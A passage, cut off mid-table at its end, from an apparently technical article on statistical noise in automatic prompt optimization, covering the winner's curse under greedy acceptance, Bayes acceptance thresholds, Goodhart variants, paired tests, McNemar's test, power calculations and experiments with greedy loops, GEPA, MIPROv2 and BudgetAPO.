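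Keeping the best-scoring candidate lowers performance on average only if the proposed changes are harmful on average and the test is too noisy to show it. The first condition is plausible for a prompt that already works, because there are more ways to break it than to improve it. In Hu and Tang's experiments, most rewrites after the first were harmful.

Even a single candidate can produce a winner's curse, because the loop keeps only candidates that appear to improve performance. Hu and Tang consider one candidate that actually lowers performance by e, the typical error in its score. Its score is unbiased across all tests, but greedy acceptance keeps the candidate only when the error is large enough to make the loss look like a gain. This happens about 16% of the time, and in those cases the measured gain is too high by about 1.53e on average.

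Now suppose that each round produces four candidates, all truly 3 points worse than the incumbent. The variance is 0.1 per item, the errors are independent between candidates, and every round uses a fresh selection set. With 16 items:

1. The noise is √(0.1 / 16), or about 7.9 points.
2. To look better than the incumbent, a candidate needs a lucky error of more than 3 points. This is only 0.38 standard deviations, so it happens 35% of the time.
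3. All four candidates fail to do so with a probability of 0.65 × 0.65 × 0.65 × 0.65, or about 18%.
4. Greedy acceptance therefore replaces the incumbent in about 82% of rounds. Each replacement costs 3 points, so the expected loss is about 2.5 points a round.

The same calculation for larger selection sets gives these results:

| Selection items | Noise | Chance of accepting a harmful change | Expected loss per round |
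|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 7.9 points | 82% | 2.5 points |
| 64 | 4.0 points | 64% | 1.9 points |
| 256 | 2.0 points | 23% | 0.7 points |
| 1,024 | 1.0 point | 0.5% | 0.01 points |

Every accepted change has a measured gain, because changes without one are rejected. With 16 items, an accepted change that lowers true accuracy by 3 points has an average measured gain of 6.8 points. After ten rounds, the log would contain about eight apparent improvements, while true accuracy would be about 25 points lower. Hu and Tang's third proposition describes this steady decline for any set of equally harmful candidates.

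A developer could see the decline by plotting the incumbent's score at the start of each round, which is unbiased because each round draws new items. The logged gains don't show it. A single score from 16 items is too noisy to show much, but a drop of 25 points over ten rounds would be easy to see.

Testing more candidates per round makes the problem worse, because the additional candidates are no better and only add chances of a lucky score. When all the candidates are harmful and there are 16 selection items, the loop accepts a harmful change in 35% of rounds with one candidate, 82% with four, and nearly all with 16. With 256 items, going from four candidates to 16 raises the rate from 23% to 66%.

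Real proposals vary, so suppose the true gains still average −3 points but have a spread of 3 points. About one proposal in six is then a real improvement. With 16 items in the selection set, greedy acceptance still loses about 1.4 points a round, because the test is too noisy to pick out the good candidates. With 256 items and proposals of the same quality, it gains about 0.4 points a round, so the size of the selection set determines whether the loop helps or harms performance.

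### How large a gain should be before a change is kept

Hu and Tang's second proposition gives the acceptance rule with the highest expected true improvement for one round. It shrinks each candidate's measured gain towards μ and keeps the best candidate only if the adjusted gain is positive. When there is no shared error, this is the same as requiring

measured gain > −μ × e² / s²

The threshold rises when proposals are more harmful on average and when the test is noisier. It falls when proposals vary more, because a high score is then more likely to come from a real improvement.

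For the mixed proposals above, with μ = −3 and s = 3, the threshold is 20.8 points with 16 items and 1.3 points with 256. Both require a net gain of at least four correct answers, because e² is v divided by n and the threshold in points therefore shrinks in proportion to the number of items. The best of four candidates reaches the threshold in about 1% of rounds with 16 items and about 39% with 256. A developer who used this rule with 16 items would almost always keep the starting prompt, which is the right decision if the proposals really are this poor.

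A conventional significance test sets a different threshold because it depends only on the noise, not on μ or s. A one-sided test at the 5% level requires a gain of 1.64 × e, which is 13 points with 16 items and 3.2 points with 256. For these proposals, that threshold is too low with 16 items and too high with 256.

Greedy acceptance sets the threshold at zero. If errors are independent and candidates differ in true quality, this rule is best only when μ is exactly zero. If proposals help on average, as they may when the starting prompt is a single vague sentence, the best threshold is below zero, and the loop should sometimes accept a candidate that scored slightly worse than the incumbent. In the first worked example, where every candidate is 3 points worse and s is zero, no measured gain is large enough to justify a change, because even a very high score is due to luck in the test.

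Shared errors complicate the rule. If all four candidates in a round beat the incumbent by a wide margin, they may all be good, or the incumbent may have done unusually badly on those items. The full version of Hu and Tang's formula therefore uses the round's average gain as well as the winner's own.

The rule also needs values for μ, s and the noise. A loop can estimate the noise from its own item-by-item marks, but μ has to come from elsewhere, such as a pilot run that scores candidates on a large set. Even with the right values, the rule covers only the current round and leaves out how a change might affect later proposals.

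### Where the assumptions fail

The worked example relies on several simplifications, and some of them change its numbers considerably.

Scores on 16 items move in steps of 6.25 points, so candidates often tie with the incumbent, and greedy acceptance rejects ties. The normal curve ignores ties, so it overestimates the chance of accepting a harmful change. Counting in whole items, with the same true loss and variance, lowers that estimate from 82% to about 59% and gives an expected loss of 1.8 points a round. With 256 items, the corrected figures are about 19% and 0.6 points.

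Assuming independent errors is also unrealistic, because the candidates in a round share an incumbent and a selection set. If half of the noise variance is shared, the normal calculation gives an acceptance rate of 65% with 16 items and 18% with 256. Four candidates with correlated errors have fewer separate chances of a lucky score. Neither correction removes the decline or the advantage of the larger set.

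The model also assumes that proposals stay equally harmful however far the incumbent has fallen, which can't remain true for long. A worse prompt is easier to improve, so μ should rise towards zero and the decline should slow. The projected loss of 25 points over ten rounds is therefore an extrapolation, and Hu and Tang limit their result to cases where the proposals and the noise don't change.

Hu and Tang point out that true gains can also have heavy tails, meaning that extreme values are more common than in a normal distribution. In their runs, an occasional rewrite was catastrophic. The noise also differs between candidates, because a rewrite that changes many answers has a less reliable score than one that changes few. Of two equally harmful candidates, the one that changes more answers is more likely to reach the top by luck.

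Heavy tails in the errors can make the winner's curse much larger. Van Hasselt cites an upper limit that holds for errors of any shape. When all K candidates have equally noisy scores, the winner's expected overstatement can't exceed √(K − 1) standard deviations of the noise. For thirty candidates the limit is 5.4 standard deviations, compared with an expected overstatement of about 2 if the errors are normally distributed.

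Most loops break the assumption that each round uses fresh items. When a loop reuses one selection set, the luck that raised the incumbent's score also counts in the next comparison, which can make it harder for later candidates, including good ones, to replace it. If the rewriting model has seen the selection items, its candidates may also fit them. The shared error may then not average zero, and the formulas for overstatement and drift no longer apply.

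### Regressional Goodhart

The winner's curse is closely related to Goodhart's law, usually paraphrased as "a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target." Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four ways this can happen. In the simplest, regressional Goodhart, the measure equals the goal plus random noise. Anyone who selects for a high measure also selects for high noise, so the selected cases score higher on the measure than on the goal. Manheim and Garrabrant consider this unavoidable with any inexact measure.

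Regressional Goodhart by itself inflates the selected candidate's score but doesn't lower performance. In Manheim and Garrabrant's model, cases with a high measure are still better on average than the rest, only not as good as they look. Hu and Tang describe the downward drift in their third proposition as regressional Goodhart, but the drift also depends on what the selected candidate replaces. Choosing the highest scorer of four equally harmful candidates is no worse than picking one at random. The damage comes from using that score to replace an incumbent that is better than all four.

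*Embedded Agency* (2019), an overview of open problems in the theory of AI systems that are part of the world they act on, suggests that regressional Goodhart is the easiest kind to overcome and that the solution is to "just use Bayes". Shrinkage and the Bayes threshold both do this. They work only as well as the prior they use, but the prior matters less as the selection set grows.

Neither remedy is enough for extremal Goodhart, in which optimization reaches candidates for which the measure no longer tracks the goal as it did before. Suppose a grader for the chat service's answers gives longer answers higher scores, and among ordinary answers the longer ones are better. A prompt that produces pages of repetition could get a top score from that grader, even on ten thousand items.

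Whether over-optimization is useless or harmful can also depend on how often extreme errors occur. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) distinguish a weak Goodhart's law, where over-optimizing a measure does nothing for the goal, from a strong one, where it damages the goal. They prove that which one holds depends on the tails of the discrepancy between the measure and the goal, and that long tails favour harm. A developer can't easily use a small selection set to rule out harm, because rare, extreme errors may not appear in it.

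## How small a change an evaluation can detect

A held-out set removes the winner's curse but not measurement noise. In the invented classifier example, the starting prompt got 71% of 600 held-out requests right and the final prompt got 69%. Another 600 requests might have put the final prompt ahead. An optimized prompt can therefore be worse than the original and still match or beat it in a fair test. The risk depends on how many items the test has and how many answers the new prompt changes.

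### The standard error of a paired difference

The noise formula for a round of the loop, e² = v / n, also applies to comparing the old and new prompts on the same n held-out items. Here v comes from the item scores, which are +1 if only the new prompt gets the item right, −1 if only the old prompt does, and 0 otherwise.

Let q be the share of discordant items in the population and Δ the true change in accuracy. The numbers average Δ. Their squares are 1 for discordant items and 0 for all others, so the squares average q. A variance is the average square minus the square of the average, which gives

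v = q − Δ²

Averaging over n independent items divides this variance by n, so the standard error of the measured change is √(v / n). With v = 0.1, the standard error is 7.1 points at 20 items, 3.2 at 100 and 1.3 at 600. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side of the measured change. For the classifier's 2-point drop on 600 requests, the interval runs from a loss of 4.5 points to a gain of 0.5.

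Hu and Tang found values of v between about 0.03 and 0.2, which give a standard error of 0.7 to 1.8 points at 600 items. To see how far off a small held-out test can be, they scored the starting prompt and the incumbent on a few fresh items after 19 rounds of optimization, then compared the measured gain with the gain on 300 other items. For loops that had selected on 16 items, the typical error was 10.7 points with 16 fresh items, 5.7 with 64 and 4.4 with 128. The average gain in those runs was only 6.2 points.

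The formula assumes that items are independent, but items that come in groups, such as several questions about one passage, often are not. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends a clustered standard error, which allows for similar results within a group. On DROP, a reading test with about 16 questions per passage, the clustered standard error of a model's score was three times the ordinary one. The same problem arises if a developer expands a classifier's test set by paraphrasing each request ten times.

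### What pairing saves

If the developer has only the two average scores, the standard error of their difference is

unpaired standard error = √(SE_old² + SE_new²)

where SE_old and SE_new are the standard errors of the two scores. At 70% accuracy, each prompt's marks have a variance of 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21 per item, so the two together have 0.42. On 600 items, the standard error is 2.6 points, twice the paired figure when v is 0.1. A comparison of averages would need about four times as many items to be equally precise.

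Pairing makes a comparison more precise because two prompts tend to fail on the same hard items, and those shared failures cancel in the difference. The variance of the paired difference equals the sum of the separate variances minus twice the covariance of the scores, which measures how far they rise and fall together. Liu and colleagues point out that a negative covariance would make pairing less precise, but Miller expects scores to be positively correlated even between unrelated models. He therefore calls the reduction in variance "free" and recommends reporting the paired difference, its standard error and the correlation between the scores.

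### McNemar's test

The confidence interval above relies on a normal approximation, which is poor when only a handful of items are discordant. The exact version of McNemar's test avoids this approximation. If two prompts are equally accurate, a discordant item is as likely to favour one as the other, so the test treats each discordant item as a fair coin toss. The p-value is the probability that the same number of tosses would split at least as unevenly as the discordant items did.

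The classifier's rise from 14 to 17 correct out of 20 falls well short of statistical significance at the usual 0.05 threshold. If the new prompt fixed three mistakes and introduced none, the two-sided p-value, which counts uneven splits in either direction, is 0.25. If it fixed six and introduced three, the p-value is 0.51.

If one prompt gets five items right that the other gets wrong, with no items the other way round, the p-value is 0.063. With six such items, it is 0.031. On a 20-item set, the difference must therefore be at least six items, or 30 percentage points, to be significant at the 0.05 level, so a fall from 14 correct answers to 9 would not be significant.

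On the 600 held-out requests, the final prompt gave 12 fewer correct answers than the starting prompt. If exactly one of the two prompts was correct on 60 of those requests, the starting prompt was correct on 36 and the final prompt on 24, and the p-value is about 0.15.

### How many items a test needs

Power is the probability that a test finds a significant difference when there is a true change of a given size. Miller recommends calculating power before running an evaluation, to check whether the test is likely to detect the change of interest.

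A two-sided test at the 5% level requires a measured change of more than 1.96 standard errors. If the true change is exactly that large, the measured change will fall short about half the time. For 80% power, the true change has to be another 0.84 standard errors larger, because a normally distributed measurement has an 80% chance of being no more than 0.84 standard errors below its average. The true change must therefore be 2.80 standard errors:

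change = 2.80 × √(v / n)

Solving for n gives

n = 7.85 × v / change²

With v = 0.1, the test needs about 314 items to detect a 5-point change and 1,960 to detect a 2-point change.

| Held-out items | Standard error | Change detected with 80% power | Chance of detecting a true 2-point loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.2 points | 8.9 points | 9% |
| 314 | 1.8 points | 5.0 points | 20% |
| 600 | 1.3 points | 3.6 points | 34% |
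| 1,960 | 0.7 points | 2.0 points | 80% |

(All figures use v = 0.1 and the normal approximation.)

With 600 held-out items, a developer would miss a true 2-point loss about two times in three. The required number of items is proportional to v, so a rewrite that changes twice as many answers needs a test set twice as large. The developer can estimate v from a small pilot by counting how often exactly one of the two prompts gets an item right.

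A test with low power also overstates the changes it detects. With 100 items, a measured change must be at least 6.2 points to be significant. If the true loss is 2 points, any test that detects it will overstate it at least threefold.

### When harmful requests are rare

A large test set still gives a sparse measure of recall, the share of harmful requests that a classifier catches, if few of its requests are harmful. If the classifier catches 16 of 20 harmful requests, its recall is 80%, with a standard error of √(0.8 × 0.2 / 20), or about 9 percentage points. Adding harmless requests doesn't reduce that error.

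Overall accuracy can hide a serious loss of recall. Suppose a test set has 20 harmful requests and 1,980 harmless ones. A new prompt misses four harmful requests that the old prompt caught, catches none that the old prompt missed, and corrects ten false alarms. Accuracy rises by 0.3 points while recall falls from 80% to 60%. McNemar's test on the harmful requests gives a p-value of 0.125, so the loss isn't significant at the 5% level.

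For recall, the sample-size formula applies only to the harmful requests. If v is 0.1 among them, a test needs 314 harmful requests to detect a 5-point change in recall with 80% power. If one request in a hundred is harmful, a random sample would need about 31,400 requests to include that many. Deliberately collecting extra harmful requests reduces the total needed, and the recall estimate remains valid if they resemble the ones the service receives. Accuracy on such a set doesn't reflect normal traffic unless the developer reweights the harmful and harmless requests.

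If the classifier catches all 20 harmful requests, the formula wrongly gives a standard error of zero. A classifier that misses 14% of harmful requests would still catch all 20 in about one of every twenty tests.

### Noise from outputs, graders and repeated optimization

Even on fixed items, a score can change from one run to the next. Miller splits the variance of an average score into two parts:

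variance of the score = (variance between items + average variance within an item) / n

The variance of an evaluation's average score comes partly from differences in difficulty between items and partly from randomness in the model's outputs on each item. Adding items reduces both parts, but asking each question K times and averaging the scores divides only the second part by K.

In Miller's example, the model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly from 0 to 100% across the questions. The variance within an item is then twice the variance between items. Asking each question twice cuts the total variance by a third, and asking four times cuts it by half, but no number of repeats can cut it by more than two thirds. The standard error should be calculated from the average score on each question, because 100 questions asked ten times are still 100 independent items.

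Miller advises against making the model less random to get a steadier score. With true-or-false questions and the same spread of difficulty, turning off random sampling means the model either always passes or always fails each item. The variance between items triples, which cancels the entire reduction in sampling noise. Turning off sampling also changes the behaviour being tested, so it makes sense only if the deployed model will run that way.

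Even with sampling switched off, Hu and Tang got slightly different outputs from run to run because the server processed requests in varying batches. When they scored the same starting prompt in different runs, up to 1.5% of the marks changed on the two classification tasks and up to 9.8% on GSM8K, where answers are longer. The starting prompt's accuracy on the same 600 GSM8K questions ranged from 61.0% to 64.3%. Comparing a GSM8K prompt with itself could therefore produce almost as many discordant items as the v = 0.1 examples assume.

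Random inconsistency in grading averages out over more items, as random variation in output does, or over several gradings of each answer. More items won't correct a shift that affects a whole session. For example, if the provider updates the grading model after the developer has scored the old prompt but before the new one, every mark for the new prompt may move in the same direction. Scoring both prompts in the same session, in mixed order, prevents most of this problem.

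Repeating the same optimization also produces different prompts. Hu and Tang ran the same loop eight times on TREC with Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model, and 16 selection items. The average held-out gain was 13.7 points, with a standard deviation of about 8 points across runs. Measurement noise on the 600 held-out items accounts for at most 2 points of that deviation, so the final prompts differed in quality. With 256 selection items, the standard deviation was about 2 points.

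| Source of variation | More held-out items | More answers or gradings per item | More optimization runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which items are in the test | reduces it | no effect | no effect |
| Random outputs | reduces it | reduces it | partly averages out |
| Inconsistent grading | reduces it | reduces it | partly averages out |
| A shift affecting a whole session | no effect | only across several sessions | only across several sessions |
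| Differences between final prompts | no effect | no effect | reduces it |

A developer can test a prompt on more items to learn whether it is better than the starting point, but learning whether an optimizer usually helps also takes repeated runs. If the standard deviation between runs is 8 points, the average of four runs has a standard error of 4 points, however large the held-out set. More runs can't make up for too few items, because even a hundred runs scored on the same 20 items would share the sampling error from those items.

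Hu and Tang's main study compared greedy acceptance with a rule based on the Bayes threshold, using eight pairs of runs in each of four settings. They calculated afterwards that the smallest difference this comparison could detect with 80% power within a single setting ranged from 2.4 to 9.9 points.

### Two prompts that tied on 24 examples

Ji (2026), in *More Debate, Same Evidence*, optimized the prompts of an automated fact-checking panel. Three copies of GPT-5.5 Chat, acting as a skeptic, an advocate and a domain expert, debate whether the supplied evidence supports a claim, and a fixed rule combines their verdicts. Ji compared seven optimized versions with the starting prompts. One version came from a search that began with the skeptic's prompt, and another came from a search that began with the domain expert's.

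| Version | 24 development examples | 120 held-out examples |
|---|---|---|
| Starting prompts | 15 correct (62.5%) | 64 correct (53.3%) |
| Skeptic first | 16 correct (66.7%) | 71 correct (59.2%) |
| Domain expert first | 16 correct (66.7%) | 61 correct (50.8%) |

The two optimized versions tied on the development examples but differed by 8.3 points on the held-out set. Ji attributes the gap to overfitting, but chance alone could easily have produced the tie. If the skeptic-first version gets 10 more items right in every 120, and misses none that the other version gets right, there is about a one-in-eight chance that a random set of 24 includes none of those extra items.

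The held-out difference looks fairly reliable. The skeptic-first version solved every item that any other optimized version solved, so it and the domain-first version differ only on 10 items that the domain-first version missed. McNemar's test gives a p-value of about 0.002. But these were the best and worst of seven versions, which form 21 possible pairs. The Bonferroni correction, a cautious adjustment that multiplies the p-value by the number of comparisons, raises it to 0.04.

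The evidence that the domain-first prompts did harm is much weaker. They scored 2.5 points below the starting prompts, a net loss of three items. Even if the two sets of prompts differed on only those three items, the p-value would be 0.25. The evidence that the skeptic-first version improved on the starting prompts falls in between. It fixed seven items and broke none, for a p-value of 0.016, but correcting for having tested seven versions raises this to 0.11. In a second test on another 120 examples, it gained 5 points, with an uncorrected p-value of 0.031.

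Ji also reports that repeated evaluations of the starting prompts varied by about 3.3 points, or four items. McNemar's test already accounts for randomness in the outputs that is independent from item to item, so this variation would be a further reason to doubt the result only if it raised or lowered scores across a whole session.

### Setting the evaluation size from measured noise

BudgetAPO, the optimizer that Liu and colleagues introduced in October 2026, measures a task's noise before deciding how many items to use. It first runs the starting prompt on 16 items and calculates σ, the standard deviation of their scores. It then sets

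number of items = (σ / 0.10)²

and rounds the result, with a minimum of 10 and a maximum of 30. This aims for a standard error of 10 points in a single prompt's score. On SuperGPQA, σ averaged 0.48, which gives 23 items. On a task that combines several instructions, many answers earned similar partial scores and σ averaged 0.23. The formula would ask for only five items there, so the minimum of 10 applied.

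For right-or-wrong marks, σ can't exceed 0.5, so the rule never requires more than 25 items. Larger sets would leave fewer rounds of search. With 250 model calls and two candidates per round, BudgetAPO can complete 11 rounds with 10 items but only 4 with 25.

The rule controls the error in one prompt's score, but the decision to keep a candidate depends on the difference between two prompts' scores. Liu and colleagues acknowledge this and explain that the variance of the difference is unknown before the candidates exist. They derive a formula for the number of items that would be enough if that variance were known. With v = 0.1, the formula gives 172 items to limit the chance of rejecting a candidate that is truly 5 points better to 20%. That number is a safe upper estimate, but with 25 items the standard error of the difference is 6.3 points, which is larger than the 5-point improvement.

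Liu and colleagues tested the rule by replacing it with a fixed 20 items. Average test accuracy across seven benchmarks fell from 71.6% to 69.8% on their main model. About two thirds of the difference came from HotpotQA, where all three runs with the rule used the minimum of 10 items. The benefit there probably came from the extra rounds of search, since comparisons on 10 items are less precise than comparisons on 20.

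BudgetAPO divides a small budget, but its selection scores are still too noisy to rule out harm. Across all five models, it returned a changed prompt in 91 of 105 runs, and 13% of those prompts scored more than a point below the starting prompt on the test set. Some of these losses may be noise, because each benchmark had at most 200 test items.

### "No significant difference" does not mean no harm

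A non-significant result means the data are compatible with no change, but they may also be compatible with a loss large enough to matter. In the classifier example, the test on 600 requests found no significant difference, yet its confidence interval includes a loss of 4.5 points. Reporting only that the drop was not significant would omit the interval, which is the most useful part of the result.

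In Hu and Tang's first experiments on Banking77, three runs with 16 selection items ended an average of 5.4 points below the starting prompt (p = 0.20). The 95% confidence interval ran from a loss of about 18 points to a gain of 7, so those runs could neither establish harm nor rule it out. Eight new runs with a changed design lost an average of 0.6 points, with a narrower interval from a loss of about 2.3 points to a gain of 1.1. A large average loss is therefore unlikely under the new design, but a loss of a point or two remains possible.

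To show that a new prompt does little or no harm, a developer has to decide in advance how large a loss would be acceptable and then check that the confidence interval excludes any larger loss. Suppose the limit is 2 points, v = 0.1, and the new prompt is truly as good as the old one. The developer again needs about 1,960 items for an 80% chance that the 95% interval excludes a 2-point loss. With 100 items, the interval extends about 6 points to either side, so the new prompt would have to measure more than 4 points better than the old one to rule out a 2-point loss.

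## What happens when one small set is reused through a whole run

The calculations for a single round assumed new items for each comparison, but most optimizers reuse one selection set throughout. Hu and Tang measured the effect of this reuse by running many loops on small, fixed selection sets and scoring the results on 600 held-out items per task.

### The experiments

In the main study, Qwen2.5 models answered the questions and rewrote their own instructions. The 1.5-billion-parameter model worked on TREC (50 question types), Banking77 (77 kinds of customer message) and GSM8K (school mathematics problems). The 7-billion-parameter model worked only on TREC. Each loop began with a one-sentence instruction, such as "Classify the question." In each of 20 rounds, the model read the current instruction and four of its mistakes, then wrote four new versions of up to 120 words each. The loop then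 chose among them by greedy acceptance, using 16, 64 or 256 selection items.

Hu and Tang first explored these settings with three runs each. They then wrote down a design and five hypotheses, drew a new held-out set, and ran 336 new loops, with eight runs for most configurations. According to the file times they report, they fixed the plan 13 minutes before the first run started and finished the analysis script ten minutes after it started, when 16 runs were complete. Two of the hypotheses concerned stricter acceptance rules, which did not beat greedy acceptance over whole runs.

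The experiments with newer models, better starting prompts, GEPA and MIPROv2 were not part of this pre-registered study. Hu and Tang planned them in a dated log, but later changed some budgets and measures and added some runs after seeing earlier results. The p-values from those experiments therefore deserve less weight.

A later check found that 12 of the 600 held-out TREC questions also appeared word for word among the questions available to the loops. Removing them barely changed the results.

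### Most rewrites after the first were harmful

In a separate group of runs, Hu and Tang scored every candidate on the held-out set, including those the loop rejected, for a total of 55 to 152 candidates per combination of models, task and software. On TREC, 75% to 100% of first-round rewrites improved on the one-sentence start. In later rounds, only 4% to 39% of rewrites improved on the incumbent, and rewrites lost 0.2 to 13.5 points on average, depending on the combination.

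A stronger rewriting model made little difference. When a 14-billion-parameter model wrote instructions for the 1.5-billion-parameter model, 9% of later rewrites improved TREC accuracy, compared with 8% when the smaller model wrote its own. These runs selected on 256 items, so the current instruction at each step was fairly well chosen and hard to beat.

Even in the first round on Banking77, none of the small model's rewrites improved accuracy, and they lowered it by 11.5 points on average. That figure comes from one round of a single run, so it is only a rough guide.

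### Selection scores and held-out accuracy

The table gives the results of the pre-registered greedy loops. The gap is the final selection score minus held-out accuracy.

| Model and task | Held-out gain, 16 items | 64 items | 256 items | Gap, 16 items | 64 items | 256 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, TREC | 13.7 ± 2.9 | 18.5 ± 1.5 | 24.2 ± 0.7 | 17.3 | 8.0 | 1.4 |
| 7B, TREC | 14.0 ± 0.7 | 19.8 ± 0.5 | 20.4 ± 0.6 | 16.6 | 5.4 | 1.3 |
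| 1.5B, GSM8K | 1.5 ± 1.7 | −1.1 ± 1.1 | 3.1 ± 1.0 | 19.6 | 12.2 | 4.9 |
| 1.5B, Banking77 | −0.6 ± 0.7 | 0.0 ± 0.5 | −0.5 ± 0.5 | 13.2 | 5.3 | 2.7 |

(All figures are in percentage points, averaged over eight runs. The ± values are standard errors across runs.)

The final selection score exceeded held-out accuracy by 13 to 20 points with 16 items and by 1 to 5 points with 256 items. This reduction was statistically significant in three of the four settings and narrowly missed significance on Banking77 (p = 0.058).

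The starting prompt can already have a gap. After subtracting that gap, the overstatement over rounds 11 to 20 averaged 13.6 points with 16 items, 7.2 with 64 and 1.7 with 256. Most of it built up early, and with 16 items it had already reached 7.6 points in the first three rounds.

On TREC, loops that selected on 16 items still gained about 14 points on held-out questions, though their selection scores rose far more. Using 256 items raised the held-out gain by another 10.5 points for the small model and 6.4 for the larger one, and the 256-item loop did better in 15 of the 16 pairs of runs.

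On GSM8K, the advantage of 256 items over 16 was 1.6 ± 2.2 points. This is compatible with no benefit, but with only eight pairs of runs, the 95% interval extends to a benefit of nearly 7 points. No acceptance rule or set size produced an average gain above 3.1 points on GSM8K.

### Why the Banking77 result does not establish harm

With 16 items, the Banking77 loops raised their selection scores by 12.5 points, while held-out accuracy ended 0.6 ± 0.7 points below the start. This is good evidence that the selection scores overstated the improvement by about 13 points. It doesn't show that the loops made their prompts worse, because the drop in held-out accuracy is smaller than its standard error and only four of the eight runs ended below the start.

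Hu and Tang had hypothesized a loss here based on the exploratory runs described earlier, but the new runs did not confirm it.

The results with larger sets are also some evidence against the simple explanation that noise caused the loss. If noise had caused a real loss with 16 items, selecting on 256 should have avoided it or found an improvement. Held-out accuracy changed by −0.5 ± 0.5 points with 256 items, so the loops found almost no improvement at any set size.

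Some individual replacements probably did harm. The eight loops with 16 items replaced the incumbent only 12 times in 160 rounds. Five of those replacements lowered held-out accuracy, four of them by at least 1.8 points. The count of five is approximate because the measurements are noisy.

### Starting from an instruction that already works

A one-sentence instruction is easy to improve, and the easy gain in the first round can hide the effect of later rounds. Starting from such an instruction, the newer Qwen3.5-4B gained 37 to 39 points on TREC and 13 to 15 on Banking77, regardless of the size of the selection set. The first round produced 90% to 112% of the final gain, so the other 19 rounds added nothing on average.

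Hu and Tang then restarted the loop from an instruction that an earlier run had produced. After that, only 5% of rewrites on TREC improved accuracy, and the average rewrite lowered it by 14 points. On Banking77, 45% of rewrites improved accuracy, but only 5% improved it by more than 2 points.

After seeing the results of the first four runs, described earlier, Hu and Tang added four more. Over all eight:

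| Task | Selection items | Gain on the selection set | Held-out gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| TREC | 16 | 14.8 | −1.5 ± 2.7 |
| TREC | 256 | 6.0 | 4.6 ± 0.9 |
| Banking77 | 16 | 11.7 | 0.2 ± 0.4 |
| Banking77 | 256 | 3.6 | 2.0 ± 0.5 |

With 16 items, a developer would have seen a double-digit gain on both tasks, but held-out performance did not improve on average. With 256 items, it improved modestly on both. The advantage of the larger set has a p-value of about 0.04, but Hu and Tang call it exploratory because they decided to extend the experiment after seeing the first half. The starting instruction for TREC happened to be the weakest of the four candidates, which may have made it easier to improve, but the comparison between set sizes is still fair because both started from it.

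### GEPA and MIPROv2

The loops above keep one incumbent and compare every candidate with it. GEPA and MIPROv2 search differently, so Hu and Tang tested whether the validation scores these optimizers use for selection are also inflated. They ran each condition five times, with Qwen3.5-4B answering the questions and a 27-billion-parameter model writing the instructions. Their results concern the score a developer sees when a run finishes. They do not cast doubt on GEPA's published gains, which Agrawal and colleagues report on separate test sets.

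| Optimizer and task | Start | Reported gain, 16 items | Held-out gain, 16 items | Reported gain, 256 items | Held-out gain, 256 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GEPA, TREC | one sentence | 38.8 | 19.2 ± 2.0 | 15.9 | 18.9 ± 1.5 |
| GEPA, Banking77 | one sentence | 18.8 | 1.2 ± 1.7 | 2.9 | 1.2 ± 0.6 |
| GEPA, GSM8K | one sentence | 6.2 | −0.9 ± 0.3 | 1.0 | −0.4 ± 0.2 |
| GEPA, TREC | optimized prompt | 25.0 | 1.6 ± 0.6 | 3.0 | 0.8 ± 0.8 |
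| GEPA, Banking77 | optimized prompt | 25.0 | 4.1 ± 0.7 | 3.7 | 1.9 ± 1.1 |
| MIPROv2, TREC | one sentence | 11.2 | 5.8 ± 2.1 | 12.1 | 11.4 ± 2.3 |
| MIPROv2, Banking77 | one sentence | 5.0 | −1.6 ± 0.9 | 2.5 | 0.1 ± 0.5 |

With 16 items, GEPA's validation gain on TREC was twice the real gain, and on Banking77 it was 18.8 points when the real gain was about 1 point. When GEPA started from a prompt it had already optimized, the validation gain was 25 points on both tasks, while the real gains were 1.6 and 4.1 points. With 256 items, the validation and real gains differed by at most about 3 points.

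Yet GEPA's held-out gains were no better with 256 items than with 16, because testing each prompt on more items leaves less of the budget for finding new prompts. The one-sentence runs had 1,000 metric calls, each of which scores one answer. Testing a prompt on 256 items uses about a quarter of those calls, so the 256-item runs found only three candidates. Hu and Tang therefore extended the comparison to 2,250 calls. By then the 16-item runs had collected 91 prompts and the 256-item runs 9, and their TREC gains were 18.5 and 19.0 points. Searching through ten times as many prompts seems to have made up for choosing among them less reliably, though the 16-item runs' validation score overstated the gain by 26.5 points.

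MIPROv2 gives a cleaner test of set size, because in almost every pair of runs it chose from the same 16 instructions at both sizes. On TREC, choosing with 256 items instead of 16 raised the real gain from 5.8 to 11.4 points, and the larger set did better in all five pairs (p = 0.001). Each trial with the larger set required sixteen times as many evaluations. With 16 items, six to nine instructions sometimes tied for the best score, and MIPROv2 kept whichever came first.

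### Results below the starting point

Several greedy loops and optimizer runs with 16 items ended, on average, below where they began.

| Method and task | Runs | Held-out change | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loop, 1.5B model, Banking77 | 8 | −0.6 ± 0.7 | −2.3 to 1.1 |
| Loop, 14B model writing for 1.5B, Banking77 | 5 | −2.3 ± 1.1 | −5.4 to 0.8 |
| Loop, 14B model writing for 1.5B, GSM8K | 5 | −3.3 ± 3.5 | −13.0 to 6.4 |
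| Loop from a working instruction, TREC | 8 | −1.5 ± 2.7 | −7.9 to 4.9 |
| GEPA, GSM8K | 5 | −0.9 ± 0.3 | −1.7 to −0.1 |
| MIPROv2, Banking77 | 5 | −1.6 ± 0.9 | −4.1 to 0.9 |

(The intervals are t-intervals calculated from the rounded averages and standard errors.)

Only GEPA's interval on GSM8K excludes zero, and it barely does. The loss is about five questions in 600, on a task where the model already scored 95%. All five runs used the same 600 questions, so the interval doesn't account for the chance that those questions favored the starting prompt. This loss is also one of many averages in these experiments, and a few would look significant by luck alone. The same caution applies to the largest average loss in the pre-registered study, 4.3 ± 1.8 points on GSM8K, which came from a loop with a different acceptance rule.

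The other intervals don't rule out harm, and in every case for which Hu and Tang give the selection score, it had risen.

### Lock-in

The single-round model predicts that a loop with harmful proposals and a noisy test keeps getting worse. Loops that reuse their items mostly didn't, possibly because of an effect Hu and Tang call lock-in. An incumbent that won through luck keeps its inflated score, so later candidates must beat that score instead of its true accuracy.

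In the harmful-request example, the incumbent scored 17 out of 20 although its true accuracy was about 70%. Suppose one new candidate has a true accuracy of 76% and another 66%, and their marks are independent of the incumbent's. Each needs at least 18 correct answers to replace the incumbent.

| Candidate's true accuracy | Chance of beating a score of 14 | Chance of beating a score of 17 |
|---|---|---|
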